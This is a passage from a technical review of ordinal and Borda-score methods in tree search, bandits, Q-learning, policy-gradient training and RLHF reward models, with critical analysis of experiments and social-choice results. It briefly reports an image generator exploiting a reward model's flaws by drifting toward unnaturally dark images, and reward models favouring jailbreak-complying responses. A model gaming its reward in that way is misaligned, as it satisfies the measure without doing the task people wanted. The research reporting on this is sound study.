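| Ordinal search | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| YOLOBOT | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Standard search | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Normalised search | 3.1 | – |
| Preference-based search | 4.3 | 3.5 |
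| MIXMAX | 5.7 | 4.7 |

The win rates and game scores behind the 2021 figures are identical to those of 2019, with only the normalised version missing, so the figures are not a replication. Dropping that version moved standard search ahead of YOLOBOT, although neither program's results had changed. Average place has this weakness because it is the Borda score on another scale. The earlier formula for places gives 2019 Borda scores of 0.82 for ordinal search and 0.58 for standard search. Average place also ignores how far apart two programs are, just as ordinal search does when it compares outcomes.

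The underlying results show a smaller advantage. Ordinal search placed above standard search in 22 of the 28 combinations, but in 15 of those the two had the same win rate and ordinal search ranked higher only on game score. It had a higher win rate in seven combinations and a lower one in six. Averaged over all 28, it won 82.1% of its games and standard search won 80.6%. The clearest difference was in points. In Whackamole, where the player collects mushrooms and avoids a cat, both programs won every game at the largest budget, but ordinal search averaged 72.5 points and standard search averaged 44.4.

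| Game and budget | Ordinal search, games won | Standard search, games won |
|---|---|---|
| Chase, 10,000 | 87.5% | 80% |
| Boulderchase, 500 | 47.5% | 30% |
| Boulderchase, 10,000 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Zelda, 500 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Jaws, 500 | 85% | 90% |

With 40 games per figure, a difference of 12.5 percentage points is only five games, which could easily be chance. Joppen and Fürnkranz found the overall advantage over the other tree searches statistically significant at the 99% level, but the 28 combinations in their test come from only seven different games.

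The figures also show each program at its best setting for each combination, and picking the best of 36 settings inflates the results. If every setting had a true win rate of one half, the best would still win about two thirds of its 40 games by luck. This helps all five tree searches about equally, but not YOLOBOT, which has no settings to tune. A separate ranking avoids the problem by keeping each setting fixed across all games and budgets. Settings of ordinal search took 16 of the first 17 places, and the best setting of standard search came 20th. This is better evidence for ordinal search than the tuned comparison, because a player of a new game can't test 36 settings first.

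It is less clear that the Borda score was responsible. Standard search needs a single number for each outcome, so Joppen and Fürnkranz scaled the game score to lie between 0 and 1, divided it by three, and added 0 for a lost game, 1/3 for an unfinished one and 2/3 for a win. Suppose a safe move leaves the scaled score at 0.50, while a risky move raises it to 0.52 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses the game with the score still at 0.50. The safe move is worth 0.5 and the risky one about 0.49 on average, because losing lowers the value by 1/3 and the extra points add less than 0.01. Standard search therefore chooses the safe move, even though the risky one wins 95% of comparisons. If losing lowered the value by 0.12 instead of 1/3, the average would favour the risky move too. Joppen and Fürnkranz accept that other numbers would probably have improved standard search.

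Normalised search did no better than standard search, so keeping values between 0 and 1 at each position can't explain the advantage. MIXMAX took more risks and came last, so risk-taking alone doesn't explain it either. The experiment can't separate the effect of Borda averaging from the effect of discarding reward sizes, because it lacks a program that stores outcomes and ignores reward sizes but combines the outcomes differently. Such a program might number the outcome levels from worst to best and average the numbers, or rank actions by the share of other actions they beat.

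### Deaths in the treatment experiment

The treatment experiment in the 2021 paper uses a bandit algorithm without a tree. The algorithm chooses one of the four treatments introduced earlier for each of 500 patients in turn, and Joppen and Fürnkranz averaged the results over 20 runs. Treatment A, which kills one patient in five, ranks first by both Borda score and average wellbeing, ahead of D, the mild, harmless remedy that always gives a wellbeing of 0.7.

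They compared UCB, which uses average rewards, with O-UCB, which uses the Borda score, and with a hierarchical version of O-UCB. A fourth algorithm, MultiSBM, learns only whether each treatment did better than the one before it. The table gives average wellbeing and the number of deaths at three of the eleven exploration settings:

| Exploration | UCB | O-UCB | Hierarchical | MultiSBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
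| 0.1 | 0.739, 42 deaths | 0.737, 40 deaths | 0.699, 3 deaths | 0.725, 55 deaths |
| 0.4 | 0.780, 80 deaths | 0.784, 84 deaths | 0.699, 5 deaths | 0.709, 67 deaths |
| 2.0 | 0.700, 71 deaths | 0.714, 83 deaths | 0.680, 33 deaths | 0.617, 101 deaths |

Giving everyone A would kill about 100 patients and yield an average wellbeing of 0.8, so at a setting of 0.4 both UCB and O-UCB had learned to use A most of the time. At 0.1, fewer patients died because the algorithms explored little, not because they were more cautious. An algorithm that sees an early death under A may then settle on D and seldom try A again.

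A has the highest plain Borda score despite these deaths because a death counts as just one lost comparison. A patient who dies under A loses to one who takes D, just as a patient with a wellbeing of 0.69 would. Replacing average wellbeing with the Borda score therefore made almost no difference to how much risk the algorithm accepted. With the other three treatments unchanged, A would keep the highest Borda score until it killed more than about 31% of patients, compared with 30% for average wellbeing.

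O-UCB achieved slightly higher wellbeing than UCB at ten of the eleven settings, by at most about 0.02. This may be because A's lead over the other options is larger in Borda score than in average wellbeing. A leads D by 0.13 in Borda score and 0.1 in average wellbeing, and it leads no treatment by 0.47 and 0.2. With the same exploration bonus, O-UCB therefore assigns fewer patients to no treatment.

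The hierarchical version compares the treatments in stages. The first stage considers only whether patients are dead or alive. On this scale, C and D tie with a Borda score of 0.67, A has 0.53 and B has 0.13. The algorithm then removes every treatment that is worse than the leading one according to a Mann–Whitney test. In the second stage, it compares the remaining treatments on the full scale, where D always beats C. It repeats the procedure for each patient, so a removed treatment can return if the evidence changes.

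The test still trades deaths against cures, although Joppen and Fürnkranz say that their method avoids this. They set the threshold at 0.65 standard deviations, far below the 1.64 that a one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires. After 11 patients on each of A and D, two deaths under A are enough for the algorithm to remove it. A treatment that killed 1% of patients would stay in use until the algorithm had tried it and a harmless one about 2,800 times each. With enough data, the algorithm would also reject a treatment that killed one patient in a million and cured all the others. A doctor who uses it still has to decide how much risk of death is acceptable, by choosing the threshold and the number of patients.

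### Ordinal Q-learning

Q-learning applies when a program has no simulator to plan with and must learn from its own experience. The program keeps a value for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting less. Zap and colleagues replaced this value with a list D(s, a) of how often each reward level is likely to follow action a in state s. After each step the program updates the list:

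$$D(s,a) \leftarrow D(s,a) + \alpha\big[e_i + \gamma D(s',a^*) - D(s,a)\big].$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with a 1 for the reward level just received and 0 elsewhere, s′ is the next state, and a\* is the best action in that state. The learning rate α was 0.1, and the discount γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, was 0.9. The program then turns each list into proportions and computes Borda scores from them as in tree search. For ordinal deep Q-networks, Zap and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each action to predict that action's list.

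These scores compare single rewards, while tree search compares the final outcomes of whole playouts. Turning the lists into proportions also discards the number of rewards, so an action followed by ten top-level rewards gets the same score as one followed by three.

Zap and colleagues tested the method on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the highest possible score is 200. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm up to a given height. They averaged the results over 10 runs for Q-learning and 5 for deep Q-networks. They also ran the standard algorithms after subtracting the lowest reward from each reward and dividing by 100, to imitate a task whose designer hadn't tuned the rewards.

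With Q-learning on CartPole, the ordinal version did better than the standard one after 400 episodes and reached the top score sooner in a run of 10,000. On Acrobot, the standard version learned faster, but after 10,000 episodes both succeeded in about 30% of attempts. With deep Q-networks, both versions scored close to 150 on CartPole after 160 episodes, while the standard network with changed rewards stayed below 100. After 1,000 episodes on Acrobot, both succeeded almost every time, compared with 60% for the standard network with changed rewards. The ordinal network took about 13 hours for that run, compared with about six and a half for the standard one.

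The comparison with changed rewards, which looks like the strongest argument for the ordinal method, shows that standard learning was sensitive to the zero point and size of the reward scale. It doesn't test the claim that distances between rewards are arbitrary, because subtracting a constant and dividing by 100 keeps the relative distances the same. A version of standard learning that rescaled its rewards automatically might also have worked after the change. A better test would have changed the spacing of three or more reward levels while keeping their order.

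CartPole also can't test Borda averaging, because it has only two actions. Each action therefore has one opponent, and its Borda score is its win probability against that opponent. Ranking by the share of opponents beaten or by the average squared win probability would put the same action first.

### Win rates against a program's own attempts

More recent experiments use policy-gradient methods, in which a program directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions. It makes several attempts at a task, then raises the probability of actions that did well and lowers it for those that did badly. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tested win rates as the measure of how well an action did. The program makes eight attempts from the same starting state. At a given moment, each attempt gets +1 for every other attempt that goes worse from then on, −1 for every one that goes better and 0 for a tie.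 The average of these scores is the credit for the attempt's action at that moment, and it equals twice the win rate minus 1.

The opponents are the program's other attempts, so actions it chooses often carry more weight than those it rarely tries. This opponent distribution changes as the program learns, and it differs from the one in ordinal tree search, which weights all actions equally.

Yu compared this method with GRPO, a widely used method that gives each attempt its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Both methods assigned credit at the same moments, so the comparison comes close to isolating the loss of reward sizes. Yu fixed the statistical tests in advance and ran each method 10 times:

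| Task | Win rates | GRPO with numerical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 1481 ± 162 | 1622 ± 208 |
| Hopper (a hopping robot) | 1881 ± 414 | 1914 ± 417 |
| LunarLander | 262 ± 4 | 252 ± 13 |
| Acrobot | −128 ± 94 | −129 ± 93 |

None of the differences was significant. LunarLander was the only task where the results were precise enough to show that the two methods' scores differed by at most 10% of GRPO's gain over random play. On the other tasks, discarding reward sizes could still cause a moderate loss. PPO, a stronger method that uses numerical rewards and also learns to predict them, scored 4488 on HalfCheetah, about three times as much as the win-rate method. Adding a similar predictor trained on comparisons raised the win-rate method's score to 2196, less than half of PPO's.

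Yu also confirms the problem with rare disasters. Suppose one action always gives 0, while another gives 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of comparisons but averages −1.1, and training on win rates moves towards it. GRPO also converged on the second action in all 20 runs of this test, although it uses numerical rewards. It divides by the standard deviation of each group of rewards, which is very large when the group contains a −20, so the penalty shrinks. Numerical rewards therefore protect against rare disasters only if the training method doesn't shrink large penalties in this way.

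Errors in the comparisons mattered most when they affected clear cases. On LunarLander, reversing a random 25% of the comparison results cut the average score from 262 to 70. When about the same share of errors was concentrated on near-ties, the score fell only to 258. Adding the predictor kept the score at 259 even with random reversals.

### Testing the parts separately

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) changes only how language-model training uses the scores of a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. For each prompt, the language model writes eight answers. GRPO uses the standardised scores, while GOPO gives the best answer 2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. If there are no ties, these values are 4B − 2, where B is an answer's Borda score within the group.

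OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the two methods' answers after equal numbers of training steps. For the largest model, it preferred GOPO in 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and in 46% to 59% on chat. The advantage is modest and may not come from the Borda values. For eight answers, GOPO's values are spread about 31% more widely than standardised scores, which makes the training steps larger. GOPO matched GRPO's best score on held-out prompts in about half as many steps, but at that point the judge rated its answers about the same as GRPO's final ones. Larger steps would produce the same pattern by speeding up learning. Multiplying GRPO's values by 1.31 would have been a simple way to test this explanation.

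Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, included a control that the 2019 experiments lacked. They trained an image generator in three ways. One used a reward model's scores directly, another turned the same scores into win rates within each group of eight images, and the third took win rates from a different model that compares two images at a time. The untrained generator scored 61.30 on their test of how well images match their descriptions:

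| Training signal | Test score |
|---|---|
| Scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons | 69.46 |

Discarding the score sizes added 0.70 points, and changing the judge added another 5.14. Wang and colleagues still call the switch to relative comparison the key stabilising factor, because it greatly reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark images that training on scores had caused. This supports using win rates to guard against exploiting a reward model's flaws, but most of the improvement on the test came from the better judge. Yu's results are consistent with this. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model, put pairs of lunar landings in the right order 55% of the time when it scored each landing separately and 66% when it ranked them together.

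The control still doesn't test Borda averaging. Win rates derived from scores can't form cycles, so without ties the eight images always get Borda scores of 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. A positional rule with different steps between ranks, such as one that gives more weight to first place, would discard the same information about the sizes of the original scores and might do better or worse.

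*LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brings a version of the score back to tree search, this time for mathematics problems. Each position in the tree is a complete solution, which a language model criticises and rewrites to produce the next. A second model compares pairs of solutions, and what the paper calls an enhanced Borda count ranks them. This method counts how many solutions each one beats, directly or through a chain of wins, so it is closer to a Copeland score than to the Borda score. With 16 attempts per problem, the system solved 8 of 30 problems from a 2024 American competition, against 2 when the language model rated its own solutions. Both the judge and the ranking method differed between these two results, so they can't show what either contributed.

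*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compared two ways of turning a judge's comparisons into rewards for long written answers. Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight gave an overall score of 46.25, against 38.98 when the judge rated each answer separately. Three elimination tournaments per group scored 52.28 with only 21 judgements. Tournament winners go on to meet each other, so good answers face stronger opponents than they would if every pair met once. The six-point gain over comparing all pairs suggests that weighting all opponents equally may not be best for training.

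## Borda rankings in reward models trained on human comparisons

Reward models for chatbots can rank responses by Borda score without anyone intending it, unlike the programs in the previous section, whose designers chose to compute win rates. To build a reward model, a developer shows annotators two responses to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. The model learns from these choices to give each response a number, called its reward. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with high rewards. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

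Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards as the hidden strengths of the responses:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. When annotators disagree, there may be no set of rewards that reproduces all the win probabilities, in which case the fitted rewards only approximate them.

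### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda ranking

Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons among n responses to one prompt, draws both responses in each comparison uniformly at random, and lets every response have any reward at all. With P(x ≻ y) for the share of annotators who prefer x, training minimises

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x,y} P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big).$$

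At the minimum, a small change in any single reward has no effect on the loss, so the derivative with respect to r(x) is zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x)} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) - P(x \succ y)\Big] = 0.$$

The fitted model therefore gives each response the correct average win probability, even if its individual probabilities are wrong. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all n responses y. This function is the same for every response and increases with t. Since f(r(x)) includes x's comparison with itself, which contributes 1/2, the condition becomes f(r(x)) = (n−1)B(x) + 1/2. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This holds whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

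*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Fitting the model gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green:

| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

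All three fitted probabilities are off by about 18 percentage points, and one is on the wrong side of 50%. But red's two figures average 70% in both columns, and blue's average 60%. Red has the highest reward although three of the five people like blue best. (The win probabilities are those of the earlier actions a, b and c, with blue as a and red as b.)

If a response wins every comparison, no finite reward for it minimizes the training loss. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, avoid this by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of each reward. The rewards still follow the Borda order, because the term the penalty adds to the first-order condition also increases with r(x).

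Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for RLHF, but the mathematics is older. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition on average win probabilities to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the condition in 1952, and Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues published the closest earlier version of the ranking theorem in 2009.

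Siththaranjan and colleagues added an explanation of why the model is usually wrong. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, passing errors of judgement, and the instructions the annotator received. For example, HH-RLHF, a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, combines comparisons by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness. A single reward model trained on both has to average over the two, and the theorem shows that it averages win probabilities.

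In the idealised version of RLHF, training the language model on these rewards multiplies the original probability of each response $x$ by $e^{k r(x)}$ and rescales, where $k$ is the strength of the training. If the model starts out naming each colour equally often, $k = 1$ gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. With $k = 5$, red gets 82% and blue 18%, so strong training turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the model names each colour.

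Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO still produces a Borda ranking. With enough data, the higher a response's Borda score, the larger the factor by which DPO multiplies its probability. A related method, identity preference optimisation, uses the Borda score as its objective.

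### How sampling sets the opponent distribution

The proof also works if some responses appear more often than others, as long as the developer draws both responses in a comparison independently from the same distribution. The rewards then follow a weighted Borda score, which weights each opponent by its probability under that distribution. A language model usually writes the responses, so the weights depend on what it tends to write.

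This can change which response gets the highest reward. With the win probabilities above, red leads blue only if green has more than a fifth of the weight. If the model writes "red" and "blue" 45% of the time each and "green" 10%, blue scores 0.555 and red 0.505. Switching from a model that writes "green" more than a fifth of the time to one that rarely does would therefore reverse the ranking, even if the annotators' preferences stayed the same.

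If the developer pairs responses in some other way, such as matching good ones with good ones, the rewards may not follow any Borda ranking. The fitted model still reproduces each response's win rate against the responses it was compared with, but these now differ from one response to another. The model partly corrects for this, as chess ratings do when they place a player who wins half their games against grandmasters above one who wins 70% against beginners.

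Near-copies of a response distort the weights, as described earlier for duplicate actions. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified training loss by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that corrects for this. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other, so two paraphrases of one answer split the weight. Under some smoothness conditions, adding a near-copy then hardly changes the rewards. However, the developer must choose how to measure distance between responses, and that choice affects the ranking.

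Changing how the labels are prepared can change the ranking rule from Borda to Copeland. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. A 60% preference then enters the data as 100%, and a response's average over its opponents becomes the share of them it beats, which is its Copeland score. In the colour example, blue scores 1, red 1/2 and green 0, so the winner changes from red to blue even though the loss function is the same.

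### Linear rewards and unanimous preferences

In practice, a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it can't learn a separate reward for each one. It computes rewards from features of the text, which ties the reward of one response to those of others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest version, which they call linear social choice. In this version, every response has a list of numerical features, and both the annotators' ratings and the fitted reward are weighted sums of these features.

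With unrestricted rewards, the ranking respects unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards can violate unanimity. Their example has two features and two groups of voters. For illustration, suppose two thirds of voters want both features to be high and weight them equally, while the other third care only about the first feature and want it to be low.

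| Response | Features | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | slightly below 0 |

When a, b and c are the only responses, the groups disagree about every pair, so the Borda scores are 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3, and the best unrestricted rewards are equally spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The first feature's values, 2, 1 and 0, are also equally spaced. A weight of 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second therefore fits these three responses as well as possible.

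Now add c′, a near-copy of c that gives up a little of the first feature for twice as much of the second. Both groups prefer c′ to c. But the fitted reward almost ignores the second feature, so it ranks c′ below c. The unanimous verdict has little influence on the weights, because two nearly identical responses get nearly the same reward whatever the weights are. (The full example also includes near-copies of a and b, which keep the weights close to their original values.)

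The violation harms the voters very little here, since c and c′ are almost the same. Still, a guarantee proved for unrestricted rewards can fail in a model of limited size. The theorem covers a wide class of convex training losses, including Bradley–Terry and hinge loss. Training with any of these losses can also fail to produce a majority ranking that a linear reward could express.

Ge and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds a ranking from Copeland scores, and the ranking must respect every unanimous preference and be achievable with a linear reward. The rule solves a series of linear programs instead of minimising a loss, so it doesn't fit easily into neural network training.

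In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether ordinary training could satisfy the axioms with a better model or better data. They treat principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. This makes unanimity more relevant, because one response is often both more helpful and less harmful than another, while hundreds of annotators seldom all agree.

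Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with a larger model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. The number of responses in their examples grows with the model, from 4 for a linear reward to 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. The failures therefore come from having more responses than the model can fit freely, which is normal for a reward model.

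A linear reward fitted to comparisons respects unanimity if at least two voters want different things and the feature differences between compared responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Uniform directions don't suffice if the lengths vary. A developer can easily rescale the lengths, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons.

Even with such data, the reward can violate majority rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% another, the majority axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, but a developer may prefer a compromise. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm designed to reduce violations rather than eliminate them. On synthetic and real preference data, it violated unanimity and majority rankings less often than a linear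 Bradley–Terry model.

### How well the ranking reflects average utility

Win probabilities don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, but a response that includes the information wins only 20% of comparisons with one that doesn't. Asking users to rate responses numerically and fitting the ratings by least squares would recover the average, if the ratings were honest and on a common scale.

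Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose in this way. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. The *distortion* of a method is

$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest average utility of any response}}{\text{average utility of the response chosen}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the method can lose up to four fifths of the achievable utility.

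Each user chooses probabilistically according to their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0, every choice is 50/50. At β = 5, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of cases, but picks the better response only 62% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1.

Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of Borda is at most on the order of β², and that for large β it is at least about β. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* nearly closed this gap in 2026 with an upper bound of

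$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Half of this number is a lower bound for every method if each user makes only one comparison, and maximal lotteries achieve it.

| β | Chance of preferring a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Upper bound for Borda | Lower bound for every method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5.07 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10.0 | 5.0 |

At β = 5, the response with the highest Borda score has at least about a fifth of the best possible average utility. This guarantee is weak, but it doesn't depend on the number of responses, and no method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee more than about two fifths.

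An example with two responses shows the source of the unavoidable loss. One user in ten values x at 1 and the others value it at 0, while everyone values y at 0.045. With β = 5, x wins 49.9% of comparisons, so y ranks first, although x has more than twice the average utility. The curve σ flattens at large differences, so the one user with a strong preference counts for little more than a user with a mild one. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the same win rate could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers y. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each annotator for two comparisons can reveal the mix of preferences in the population, under some assumptions about its structure.

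These bounds apply when training can move the language model any distance from its starting point. In practice, developers keep the model close to that point, and the results for RLHF are then much worse. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and that it is unbounded if the developer draws the two responses in a pair in a correlated way. The Borda theorem doesn't prevent this because it only fixes the order of the rewards. When the model has to stay close to its starting point, training balances reward against distance, so the sizes of the rewards matter too.

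### Whether the Borda ranking is a defect

*Jackpot!* calls the choice of red counterintuitive because three of the five people prefer blue to everything else. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) objects more generally that choosing a training loss also means choosing a voting rule, so developers who use the standard loss have accepted Borda's violations of majority rule, usually without discussing them.

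Halpern and colleagues also describe the case for Borda, which is that it favours responses acceptable to many people over those with strong but narrow support. Red is nobody's last choice, while two people in five put blue last. They add the familiar criticism that this can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. The distortion results support neither side, because Copeland, which always elects a majority winner, has the same upper bound as Borda.

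For language models, the case for red has a further weakness because it depends on how often green appears in the sampled responses. The developer's choice of language model and sampling settings determines that frequency, so, like the actions a designer adds, it is poor evidence of how strongly people prefer blue to red.

Annotators can vote strategically here too, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red would fall from 7 points to 4, green would rise from 2 to 5, and blue would win with 6. Annotators would need to know something about the other responses and to coordinate, which is easier for an organised group of users than for paid annotators who see random pairs.

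Xiao, Shi and colleagues defended RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). According to Dong, Yu and Poupart's summary in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF does follow majority rankings and select Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. For the recorded labels, this follows from the Borda theorem. With one label per pair, every win rate in the data is 0 or 1, so a response that wins all its comparisons has a Borda score of 1 and comes first.

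But a single label may not match the majority preference of the population. Suppose a different random person labels each pair of colours. Red always beats green and beats blue with probability 0.4, so red comes first with probability 0.4. Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36, and otherwise all three colours tie. Red is therefore slightly more likely than blue to come first alone, even though most people prefer blue to red. A reward model also pools labels from similar prompts, so win rates between 0 and 1 return. By this argument, RLHF can be consistent with its own data, but the result may still go against what most people want.

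### Other training methods

Several proposals replace the Borda rule. *Jackpot!* recommends maximal lotteries, and a method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards one by having it compete against other versions of itself. In the colour example, a model that followed the maximal lottery would always answer blue.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the reward model and change the loss. If Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, their "soft Copeland" loss for one comparison is

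$$-\tanh\!\Big[b\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

The first term levels off once Δ is clearly positive or negative, so getting a comparison right lowers the loss, but widening the margin after that barely lowers it further. The constants b and τ control how sharply the term levels off, and λ keeps the rewards finite.

The name of this loss is misleading. An and colleagues prove that it favours the majority's choice when there is a single pair, but with more responses it trades the pairs off against each other, weighting each by its margin of victory. When the curve is very steep and λ is small, the loss therefore picks the ranking that agrees with the largest number of individual choices. This is Kemeny's rule, a different voting rule for which the paper has a separate loss. When λ is large, the reward differences all stay small, tanh is almost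 linear, and the rewards return to the Borda order. A developer who uses this loss to avoid the Borda order has to check that λ is small enough. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to always choosing a single response. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, RLHF and Nash learning both give the first answer every time, unless they are penalised for moving away from the starting model. Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data don't generally reveal these shares, but they do set upper limits on them. Everyone whose favourite is x prefers x to every alternative, so x's share can't exceed its lowest win probability. For the colours, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0 for green. These add up to 100%, as the shares must,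 so each share equals its limit, and a proportional model would answer blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Proportional answers suit questions of taste better than questions of safety, where a response that 5% of people like best may be one that nobody should receive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest change, a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. In tests on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, the model detected the conflict between the two without being given any information about it. Marking down responses with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

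### Tests on real preferences

Dong and colleagues examined how well a single reward can fit real preferences, using ratings of jokes (the Jester data set), rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. They used two pretrained language encoders to turn each item into a list of features, and varied how many features the reward model could use. They then split the fitted model's error into the part that comes from features too coarse to tell items apart and the part that comes from preferences no single reward can reproduce, such as cyclic ones.

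As the number of features grew, the error from coarse features fell but the error from inconsistent preferences rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse.

The split is useful, but it doesn't support that conclusion. A model can always leave extra features unused, so adding them can't make the best possible fit worse. In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle, each beating the next with probability 2/3. The best fit gives all three the same reward, both with a coarse feature that can't distinguish two of them and with features that distinguish all three. The total error is the same in both cases, but the split attributes it to coarse features in the first and to inconsistent preferences in the second. If the total rose in the experiments, the likely causes are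 limited data, incomplete training or features that didn't strictly add to the earlier ones.
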